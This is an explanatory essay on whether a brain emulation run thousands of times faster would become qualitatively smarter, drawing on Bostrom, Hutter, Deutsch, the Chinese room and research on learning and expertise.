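# Whether a greatly sped-up human mind would become qualitatively smarter

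## What is being asked about a sped-up human mind

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. Nobody has built one. The idea interests philosophers and computer scientists partly because a program, unlike a brain, runs faster on faster hardware, so an emulated person might do a great deal of thinking in very little calendar time. The speed-up factor is how many times faster the emulation runs than the biological brain. At a factor of 1,000, one calendar day contains about 2.7 years of subjective time, which is time as the emulated person experiences it. At 10,000 it contains about 27 years, and at a million about 2,700.

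Would someone who spent those years thinking come out with a better mind, or would they only have done more thinking? Some writers hold that a human mind can already understand anything that any mind can, and lacks only time. Others expect centuries of learning to make the person more able. Still others think that speed leaves the mind's design and its limits unchanged. These writers can easily argue about different things, because "smarter" has several meanings and so, less obviously, does "sped up".

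### How far off an emulation is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The thought experiment needs an emulation because the copy has to think as the original person would for centuries, in situations for which no record exists.

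In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the physician who led that project, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also estimates a few decades, though it draws on the same group of scientists. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic human brains, pieced together from many people's data, and considers copying one person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step.

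Present models are a long way short of this. Schons describes the nearest attempt at human scale, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, and the team had to extrapolate the wiring from a coarse brain scan. Work on flies is further along. In September 2026 Google Research, in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games, which led Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, to write that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from the fly's senses to its movements.

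A thousandfold speed-up is further off than emulation itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a LessWrong memo, roughly estimates that early emulations would run at up to about five times human speed. Speed is limited because a detailed model has to update every neuron once for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and thousands of processors have to exchange their results before the next update can begin. At human speed, each update can take 100 microseconds. At 100 times human speed, it can take only one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return, and at 1,000 times it can take only 0.1 microseconds. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore first require very different hardware, or a model that needs far less computation and still preserves the person.

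Learning is a more serious gap for this question. Most current models hold the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn, adapt or form new memories. It would gain almost nothing from a thousand years. The thought experiment therefore assumes an emulation that is not only fast but also learns, forgets and changes as the living brain would.

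### Speed, numbers and quality

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways an intellect could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains (EA Forum). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

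Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a brain emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he imagines an emulation at 10,000 times human speed that reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right, since five hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to 5.7 years, and eight hours at a million times amount to a little over 900. The outside world would look almost still to such a mind. If a flesh-and-blood friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", and would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. "Several hours" is an overestimate at 10,000 times human speed, because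 a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like some 75 minutes. The fall would seem to last nearly four hours at about 30,000 times.

An ordinary person can do everything the emulation does in that picture, including the thesis and the nap. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks humans cannot do in practice, whether or not it is better or faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom uses the gap between humans and other animals to suggest what this might be like. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar line in 1993, between weak and strong superhumanity. The same notes illustrate the distinction with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

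The collective form matters less for a single sped-up person, but anyone who can run one emulation can also run copies of it. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable crowd of slower ones, since the crowd must split up its task and spend effort on communication. A crowd brings a variety of knowledge and approaches that one person may lack, but according to the notes, a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times. It is less clear whether one particular person would do so over several centuries.

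Bostrom also distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do by creating the others. A speed superintelligence might use its extra time to design a quality superintelligence, and in that indirect sense all three forms have the same reach. But building a cleverer machine does not make a person cleverer, so the question about the emulated person concerns direct reach.

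### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, asked what receives the extra computing power. He imagined a virtual world inhabited by scans of human brains and considered what happens when different parts of that world run faster.

Suppose first that everything in the virtual world, including its people, speeds up at the same rate. The inhabitants could not tell from inside, because their thoughts and clocks would speed up together, and a conversation or a game of chess would feel as long as before. They would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. The people there would look slower but, as Hutter remarks, not dumber. The virtual society would produce more inventions per year of outside time, but no individual in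 it would feel cleverer.

If only the surroundings speed up, the effect is the same as slowing down the mind. Hutter gives the example of a worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. If the colleagues speed up, the worker gets more done, because answers arrive sooner and each decision rests on more information. In the extreme case, the worker has instant access to all information. This should improve decisions up to a point, but a mind with a fixed capacity can search through and use only a limited amount. The more information it takes in, the less time it has to reason about each piece.

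The reverse case, in which only the mind speeds up, is closest to the popular picture of a superfast thinker. To such a mind, the world seems slow and new information about it is scarce, but there is far more time to reflect on each observation. Hutter expects this extra time to produce better decisions and calls reflection a key aspect of intelligence, though he suspects that here too there is a limit to how much anyone can get from a small amount of information.

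An emulated person would live in a mixture of these conditions. A simulated study and library could run at the person's own speed, and there Hutter's first case applies. Other people, laboratories and growing crops would remain at ordinary speed. The person would see this outside world move slowly and would have to wait for it, which would hinder learning.

Hutter thinks a sped-up mind decides better, but he also concludes that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence. These views are consistent because a sped-up mind has more time to think between outside events. Its answers are better to an outside observer, but by its own clock it has just had a longer deadline. People often do better work with longer deadlines, and nobody takes this as a sign that their minds have changed.

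### One person with thousands of years

The point becomes sharper for an exact emulation. Write *s* for the complete state of a brain at one moment and *x* for what the senses deliver to it. The brain's own dynamics lead from there to a next state:

*s*′ = *F*(*s*, *x*)

An exact emulation computes the same *F* as the original brain. Speeding it up shortens the calendar time each step takes without changing *F*. So after *T* subjective years, the emulated person is in the state the original would have reached after *T* years with the same inputs. (Brains are noisy, so this means one of the states the original might have reached.) At a speed-up factor of 1,000, the original could have worked out anything the emulation can work out in a calendar month, given about 83 years in the same room with the same books.

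Speed itself therefore drops out of the question, which becomes what one person could do with thousands of healthy years. A perfectly faithful copy of a brain would also copy its ageing, so the thought experiment assumes that ageing is switched off. It also excludes editing. Bostrom lists as an advantage of digital minds that programmers could modify them easily and without destroying the original. An emulation with extra memory or new circuits might well be smarter than the person it came from, but because of those alterations rather than the extra time.

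Hutter asks whether one program is more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers but takes longer. He does not settle the question, but he observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. At least some differences in intelligence therefore cannot be differences of speed.

He also imagines outsiders who record a fast virtual world and play the recording back in slow motion. A similar recording would be a useful test for the single emulation. If we recorded its first subjective week at a speed-up of 1,000, which would take about ten minutes, and played it back a thousand times slower, we would see the original person having an ordinary week. If a recording from the five-hundredth subjective year, played back at the same pace, showed someone whose thinking we could no longer follow, then something other than speed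 would have changed. Those who think that centuries of study could make a better mind must hold that learning would cause such a change, and that the speed-up would only provide the time for it.

### Three meanings of "smarter"

In one sense, (a), a person is smarter if they get more done per calendar day. Suppose a translator needs 2,000 working hours for a long novel. Sped up 1,000 times, with the text and dictionaries inside the computer, the translator would finish in two hours. The translation would be one the same person might have produced in a year of ordinary work. A sped-up mind is smarter in this sense almost by definition, because the speed-up factor is how much more thinking it does per unit of calendar time. The exceptions are tasks in which the outside world sets the pace, such as clinical trials. An employer or a rival government might care only about this sense, and the practical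 consequences could be enormous, but there is little to dispute.

In a second sense, (b), a person is smarter if they can do more with each hour of their own thinking. Suppose that the translator, after 500 subjective years, has one subjective hour to solve a problem they have never met. They are smarter in this sense if they would do better than on the day they entered the computer. In the first hour after the switch they would certainly do no better, because the emulation starts in the same state as the original and computes the same thing. Whether they would do better by year 500 depends on what five centuries of learning do to a human mind, and no human has lived nearly long enough for us to find out.

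The third sense, (c), concerns the limits of what a mind can reach at all. Suppose a better-designed mind finds a deep new theory in physics within a week. If the emulated person would also find it, given the same data and 10,000 years, then in this sense the better mind has no advantage that more time cannot make up for. A weaker test is whether the person could understand the theory once someone explained it. A person could pass this test and fail the stronger one, just as most people who understand calculus could not have invented it. Someone who thought no better in any given hour but never ran out of hours might be smarter in sense (c) without being smarter in sense (b).

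How demanding (c) is depends on the task. Hutter points to noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn, so no mind, however good or fast, can play it better than a careful adult. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to its end, but the search is too large to carry out. Given "enough time", an emulated person could in principle play perfect chess with pencil and paper, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. So (c) is an interesting claim only if "enough time" means something like the thousands or millions of subjective years that a fast computer could supply. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess and doubts that humans are close to the upper bound on intelligence, though he admits that he cannot rule it out.

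### The psychological terms

(b) and (c) depend on working memory and chunking. Working memory holds the few items that a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. Most people notice its limits when they try to multiply 47 by 86 without paper, because they forget partial results while working out the next one. Learning reduces the load by combining several items into one, called a chunk. Someone who knows the date 1789, for example, can remember it as one item instead of four. A faster brain goes through its steps more quickly, but it can still hold only the same number of items at once.

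A heuristic is a rule of thumb that the mind uses to judge or search without checking every possibility. For example, a doctor might consider a common illness before a rare one, and a shopper might take a high price as a sign of quality. Heuristics save time, so an emulated person with time to spare might check more and guess less. But people use many heuristics without choosing to, and it is an open question how much extra time would help someone who does not notice that they are guessing.

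A conceptual repertoire is the set of concepts that a mind has or is able to form. An educated Roman did not have the concept of a gene but could presumably have formed it with the right teaching, while a dog could not. A central question in the dispute over (c) is whether there are concepts that humans could not form even with the right teaching.

Psychologists also divide intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the store of learned knowledge and skill. A retired lawyer may do worse than her grandson on a puzzle of unfamiliar shapes but draft a contract far better. Thousands of years of study would surely increase a person's crystallised intelligence, at least until they forgot things as fast as they learned them. If their fluid intelligence did not change, the emulated person would be more able per hour at everything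 they had studied but no better at problems unlike any of it, though after 3,000 years of study they might meet very few such problems.

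## The argument that any human mind can understand anything, given time

The most optimistic answer is that an ordinary person with unlimited time could eventually understand anything that any mind can, which is the strongest version of sense (c) of "smarter". People argue for this in two ways that sound alike but rest on different premises, one about what computers can do and the other about what it means to explain something.

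### Twenty poodles and a tape

The argument from computation starts with the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a short table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape. Turing modelled the machine on a person. As Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, a "computer" was then a mathematician working with pencil and paper, and the tape stands for the paper. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a universal machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can.

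In *Genius dogs*, a post to a futurists' mailing list, Bostrom (1997) applied this argument to sped-up minds. He wrote that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Whatever a finite superintelligence does is computable, so the person could compute it too. A sped-up human with the right program could therefore be a superintelligence. Bostrom guessed that the program might be simple enough to memorise, perhaps a learning rule and a few facts about a neural network's architecture.

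He then claimed that even dogs could perform at genius level. He would spend a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a paw push as the output, and then upload their brains to a planet-sized computer. He would show each dog the tape by stimulating its virtual optic nerve and read its answer from its motor nerves. The instructions would be written along one side of the tape, so the dogs would not have to remember them and could just run back and forth, carrying out one simple instruction at a time. Each dog would eventually get bored and make mistakes, but all twenty would not get bored at the same moment, so he would take the most common answer as the pack's and give any dog that disagreed a virtual electric shock. Finally, he would have the pack run a general program for intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's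 brain.

The dogs vote because a long computation leaves little room for error. Suppose each dog makes a mistake on one step in twenty, independently of the others. At least half the pack will err together on about one step in 90 million. Simulating one second of a brain's activity might take 10¹⁵ steps, so this would happen some 11 million times. A pack of forty would cut the number to about one every two seconds of simulated thought. A lone person could get similar protection by doing each step forty times and taking the majority answer, as long as they did not keep making the same mistake. Human carelessness therefore multiplies the work but does not defeat the argument.

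### Who would be the genius

Other subscribers soon objected in replies headed *Re: Genius dogs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the program would be superintelligent and the human running it would not. Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, described the simulated intelligence as a separate entity that the dogs create. Anders Sandberg (1997), who later worked on brain emulation, compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either. He added that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period without making its solutions better, and that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. In a follow-up the next day, Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent.

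All four mentioned the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book and uses it to answer incoming Chinese characters with other characters. The answers could pass for a Chinese speaker's, but the person "does not understand a word of Chinese", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts it. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. The best-known response, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rule book and paper understands Chinese.

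Searle thinks that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese, and his opponents think that something does, but they agree that the clerk doesn't. The objection to Bostrom relies only on that agreement, so it doesn't depend on whether a computer could understand Chinese. A person who simulated a greater mind for a million years would have no better claim to understand its insights than the clerk has to understand Chinese.

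Searle answered the systems reply by letting the person memorise the rule book and carry out every step in their head, so that the person is the whole system. An emulated person with centuries to work might manage this for a small enough program. They would still not speak Chinese in the ordinary sense. If someone warned them in Chinese that the room was on fire, they could work out a suitable reply without realising there was a fire. Some of Searle's critics respond that the person's head would then contain two minds, only one of which knows Chinese. If so, the emulated person could run a greater mind than their own without gaining its understanding.

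Finney also objected that the recipe presupposes the program. Anyone who already has a superintelligent program can run it far better on an ordinary computer than on a pack of dogs, so the interesting problem is how to write it. Bostrom replied that this might be surprisingly easy. He suggested that someone of normal intelligence who knows basic programming, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms, might be able to program a superintelligence after less than a week's teaching. A suitable algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might find one in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had done so because it would be too inefficient to be of any use. Even if Bostrom was right, this would be only the indirect kind of reach.

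Finney wanted to know how far someone sped up a million times would get with their own powers of reasoning. He had argued the year before that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. As a test, he suggested giving an average person hard puzzles from Mensa, the high-IQ society, and unlimited time. Bostrom answered that the sped-up person would be a superintelligence if someone had first taught them a universal intelligence algorithm. But that person would again be relying on a ready-made program, so Bostrom's answer doesn't address Finney's question.

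### The cost of simulating a mind by hand

Even as a claim about what the person could compute, Bostrom's answer runs into arithmetic. Suppose the greater mind needs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its thought. This is a middling estimate for a human brain, and so a modest one for anything greater. Someone who does one operation a second without ever resting needs 10¹⁵ seconds, and a year contains about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds:

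10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ years

The person therefore needs about 32 million years of subjective time to work through one second of the greater mind's thought. An emulation of the person running at 10,000 times human speed would need about 3,200 calendar years. At a million times, the factor in Finney's question, it would need 32 years. The emulation would have to run at 10¹⁵ times human speed to keep pace with the greater mind.

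One operation a second is optimistic, since few people can multiply two long numbers that quickly, and the person also has to find the right page. If the greater mind had 10¹⁴ connections, about as many as a human brain, and each needed only a single digit, the record would fill some 33 billion pages at 3,000 digits a page. A cleverly written program might need far fewer operations, but even with a million times fewer, or 10⁹ for each second of the greater mind's thought, the person would need 32 subjective years to work through one second of it and about 114,000 to work through an hour.

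To simulate by hand a mind comparable to a brain, a person would therefore need far longer than the thousands or millions of subjective years available in sense (c). This leaves only the theoretical point that nothing in the theory of computation stops a person from eventually writing down what a greater mind would have written.

### What paper adds

Bostrom's argument depends on the scrap paper as well as on the time. A mind with a fixed memory of *s* bits has 2ˢ possible states. If it is alone in an empty room, where nothing new reaches it and each state determines the next, it can pass through at most 2ˢ states before it returns to one it has already been in. From then on it repeats the same loop forever. Running it faster only makes the repetition start sooner. Random noise, which real brains have, could knock it out of the loop but could not take it beyond the 2ˢ possible states.

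A whole human brain has too many possible states for the loop to matter in practice. If a brain stored 10¹⁵ bits, the number of its possible states would have about 300 trillion digits, and no emulation could run through them all before the last stars went out. The limit matters more in a single piece of reasoning, which can use only a small part of the brain's storage. Someone who had 30 bits for keeping their place in a calculation could tell apart only about a billion positions in it, however long they had.

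An endless supply of paper removes this limit. A page with room for 3,000 digits can hold any of 10³⁰⁰⁰ different entries, so each new page multiplies the number of states that the person and the paper can be in together by that amount, and they never have to repeat one. The thought experiment allows this because a notebook doesn't change the brain itself, and an emulated person's notebook is only a little more storage in the computer.

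Working on paper helps less with understanding. Someone who multiplies two fifty-digit numbers on paper gets the right product without ever having the whole calculation in mind. This hardly matters in such a small case, because the person understands the method. But a long computation done by rote may have no method for the person to understand, only millions of steps that each make sense by themselves. *Aristotle's Original Idea* (2025) raises a similar reservation about universal computation, which it describes as operating at a mechanical level, remote from reasoning that people can follow, explain to one another and build on.

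### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, defends a bolder version of the argument that does not rely on simulation by hand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He develops the claim against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

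Deutsch asks what our brains are supposed to lack. If they lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable. Deutsch considers this equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural, and writes that believing in a realm only superhumans can explain is no better than believing in the Greek gods.

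Deutsch gave more detail in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A brain can already run any program, he said, within the limits of its speed and memory. Because of these limits, nobody could solve certain versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. But people can extend their speed and memory as far as any rival can. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, humans can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

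Deutsch took Rees to mean that aliens might have specialised brain parts, adapted to concepts that we lack, so that no extra speed or memory would help us. He answered that such a part could only be another computer. It would exchange electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, as other parts do, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could replace it. For example, he argued that the right device would let a person born without whatever brain tissue love requires feel love, and he thinks the same is true of mathematical insight.

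This may be a good answer to Rees, but it does not help the emulated person much. In the thought experiment they get time and paper but no new brain parts, so if they lacked a necessary part on the first day, they would still lack it after 10,000 years, unless they worked out how to build and install it. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critique of Deutsch, makes the more general objection that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence, so it cannot show that the human kind is universal. Deutsch himself guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If such rewiring counts, an ape's brain also has unlimited reach, and even Rees's chimpanzee would qualify as able to understand quantum theory.

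Deutsch therefore has to rely on what he calls software, the ability to create explanations, which he thinks humans have and other animals lack. Patel asked whether every human has it. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He accepted that brain damage can put some things out of a person's reach, but argued that a difficulty shared by a quarter of the population must lie in what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch's own relatives, by contrast, quickly picked up languages they had never meant to speak when they were forced to emigrate.

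Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some unidentified trait the twins share. This reply is weak because it could explain away almost any result, which is the fault Deutsch finds in bad explanations. Still, the twin studies do not show that there is anything lower scorers can't understand. Inherited differences might only make some people slower to learn, and a sped-up mind would have time to make up for that.

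Time alone may not be enough even if Deutsch is right. By his account, Hall could spend five centuries in a simulated study without learning any Mandarin. An emulated person would also need to keep wanting to understand, and to notice what they did not yet understand.

### Objections to universality

Deutsch still holds his view. A December 2025 profile in The Spectator repeats the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that Deutsch detests arguments that "postulate barriers to human knowledge". Deutsch's critics attack both the analogy with computers and the charge of supernaturalism.

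Computational universality is very common, which is a problem for the analogy. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that changes according to eight simple rules and can carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also universal. According to *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), this comes from the way they generate text one piece after another, and training only makes useful procedures easier to call up. Twenty poodles with a tape and a way to vote would be universal too. If being able to run any program were enough for understanding anything, the poodles and the squares would be universal explainers. Deutsch thinks humans are the only animals that are universal explainers, so he needs a further argument about explanation itself.

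No argument that a human mind can understand anything is yet as rigorous as Turing's work on computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to state the claim precisely, because researchers who try to explain neural networks need to know whether humans can understand them. It proposes, by analogy with the Church–Turing thesis, that an intelligence might be able to understand any other whose explanations are of equal complexity. But it leaves open how to define that complexity and how to prove the claim. Even a proof would cover only minds of the same class as ours, and the emulated person's better-designed rival might not belong to that class.

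The charge of supernaturalism seems to rest on a confusion between what humans cannot explain and what no being could explain. Monkeys cannot understand meteorology, but the weather is not supernatural. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, argues that Rees's position is the more scientific one, because natural selection shaped us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That makes limits on human understanding unsurprising, but it does not show that there are any, since some people understand quantum theory even though natural selection did not shape us to do that either.

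Horgan also reports that Deutsch told him "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". Every problem might have a solution even if the supply of problems never ends, just as one can count to any whole number although there is no last one. Horgan's *Is Science Infinite?*, in Scientific American, is therefore mistaken in finding a contradiction between wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and wanting it to always have more to solve.

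Deutsch's position is stronger as a rule about the burden of proof. He told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable questions, by proving that no procedure answers them. Rees gives no such explanation. He only observes that chimpanzees have limits and suggests that we might too. By this rule, nobody should accept on present evidence that a particular subject is closed to us. But the rule also applies to the claim that no subject is closed to us. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* objects that Hall's version of this claim is unfalsifiable. Deutsch grants that no experiment could refute his own version, which he regards as philosophy, and asks critics to answer it with arguments.

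The other main objection is that a quantitative limit can amount to a qualitative one. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025) holds that nothing finite is literally universal, and places humans on a continuum, far more general than a chess program but still bound by their biology. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the idea more precise in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation, up to some maximum length, would let a machine converse perfectly. The table is finite, so this works in principle, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and it would not fit inside the observable universe. Speed helps little against this growth. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, someone sped up 10,000 times could write out a table for conversations less than three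 characters longer than a normal person could cover in the same time. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) concludes that Searle's clerk, having a limited mind, could never work through such a table fast enough to seem like a Chinese speaker.

Deutsch replies that we must distinguish what a mind cannot compute from what it lacks the time or memory to compute, because the idea of a universal computer makes no sense otherwise. He is right as far as theory goes, but for the emulated person a limit on memory can be as final as any other, unless something lets a small memory handle large ideas. Rule and Piantadosi argue that chunking does this. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once, so it cannot form an idea made of six. If it first learns two chunks of three symbols and names each one, it can form the idea by combining the two names. They argue that people can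 use chunking to learn concepts they could not have expressed before.

Chunking provides the best case for sense (c), because it makes understanding take much less work than simulation. An explanation is usually far shorter than the thinking that produced it. Suppose a greater mind wrote out a theory in a trillion words, divided into steps small enough for a human to follow. At 300 words a minute, an emulated person would need about 6,300 subjective years to read it, which is less than eight months at 10,000 times human speed. If each chapter could be reduced to a few ideas to carry into the next, the reader might well understand the theory.

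Not every argument can be condensed like that. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. An emulated person could check every case by hand and be certain of the result, but might still be unable to explain why four colours are enough except by pointing to the list of cases.

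## The argument that centuries of learning would raise ability

Someone might never be able to explain why four colours are enough to colour any map and still become a much better thinker than they used to be. The more modest claim, in sense (b), is that after centuries of study the emulated person would get more out of each hour of their own thinking than they did at the start. The gain would have to come from learning, because the speed-up itself could not produce it. Bostrom (1998) accepted this point about speed in a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes a newly uploaded mind as "functionally identical to the original organic brain".

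### How learning makes later thinking cheaper

A beginner at algebra who has to solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 may try one number after another. Someone who has solved a few hundred such equations sees at once that 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply to 6, though their neurons fire no faster than before. Practice lets them recall the numbers instead of searching for them, which also uses less working memory, and they can spend the time saved on the harder parts of the problem.

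Learning a field's methods by itself helps only with familiar kinds of problem. But methods from one field often work in another. In 1838 Charles Darwin, who had been collecting facts about species for years, read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that people multiply faster than their food supply. Darwin realised that the same pressure would favour some animals and plants over others, so the idea he was missing came from political economy. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of fields a person knows. Two fields make one pair, twelve make 66, and a hundred make 4,950, though most of these pairs would lead nowhere.

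Notation helps too. Multiplying 47 by 86 is much easier than multiplying XLVII by LXXXVI, and the saving carries over to every subject that uses arithmetic. Ordinary scientists mostly inherit their notation, but someone with centuries to spare could devise more of their own. They could also improve their habits of thought, such as trying an idea on an extreme case or noticing exactly where they stopped following an argument. These habits matter most for sense (b) because they apply to subjects the person has never studied.

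Such gains compound. Suppose, for illustration, that mastering a first field takes five years, and that each field mastered cuts the time for the next by a tenth. Twelve fields would then take about 36 years instead of 60. That rate could not hold forever, because the person would then master every possible field within 50 years. At some point, learning a subject must take about as long as reading the material and working through it. Even so, a person who had reached that point would learn far faster than when they entered the computer.

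### A dozen doctorates

People could already do all this on a small scale, but few study more than one or two fields in depth, because training uses up years of their lives. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that even someone with access to a room in which a year passed for every day outside would lose too much by earning twelve doctorates there, because the degrees would take up their most productive decades. An emulated brain would not have this problem, because it does not age.

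Twelve doctorates at five years each would take 60 years, which is longer than most careers but only 6 per cent of a thousand subjective years. The benefits would also last longer. Someone who learns a new method at 60 may have ten working years in which to use it, while an emulated person who learned it in subjective year 60 would have 940 years left.

Branwen's argument removes the main obstacle to long study, but it does not show how much a twelfth doctorate would improve anyone's thinking, which depends on how much learning one field helps with another.

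### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones offers some evidence that narrow training holds people back. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators may have more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by staying in education longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can invent, so research relies more on teams, and Jones expects economic growth to suffer.

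*Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of related work by Jones, covers Nobel Prize winners and the inventors of major technologies. The average age at which they did their great work rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after Jones allowed for nationality and field. None did it before 19, and only 7 per cent had done it by 26, Einstein's age when he did his prize-winning work. Jones attributes much of the rise to longer training.

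An emulated person would escape most of this burden. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a century of study takes about five weeks of calendar time, so other researchers would add little to the literature while the person caught up with it. The person would also depend less on teams. An idea that draws on both biology and statistics may never occur to a biologist and a statistician who work together, but someone trained in both subjects has a better chance of thinking of it.

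*Against the burden of knowledge*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, disputes Jones's explanation that new ideas get harder to find because people have to learn more old ones first. It suggests other reasons why more research might yield less progress, such as growing barriers between an idea and a finished product, or scientific institutions that waste money. If these are the main causes, a mind with centuries to study would gain less from its extra training than Jones's work implies. It would still know far more than any specialist, but its ideas would face the same barriers outside the computer.

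### Advantages that need no learning

Some writers call a faster mind smarter even if it learns nothing. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom imagined human-level AIs whose software stopped improving and which acquired no new skills. He wrote that they "would still get smarter if processor speed continued to increase". Doubling the hardware's speed would let them think twice as fast, and a few more doublings would produce what he then called weak superintelligence, which is much the same as what he later called speed superintelligence. Such a mind has ordinary human abilities, so "smarter" here can only be meant in sense (a).

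Yudkowsky, who had objected to Bostrom's poodles in 1997, and Nate Soares, a fellow writer on AI risk, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its online supplement includes *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, which estimates how fast a mind could run on existing chips. Transistors can switch on and off billions of times a second, and even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose a computer needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike:

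10⁹ ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

The machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. The supplement's figure is an estimate of how fast human-style thinking could run in principle, not a forecast for a detailed brain model.

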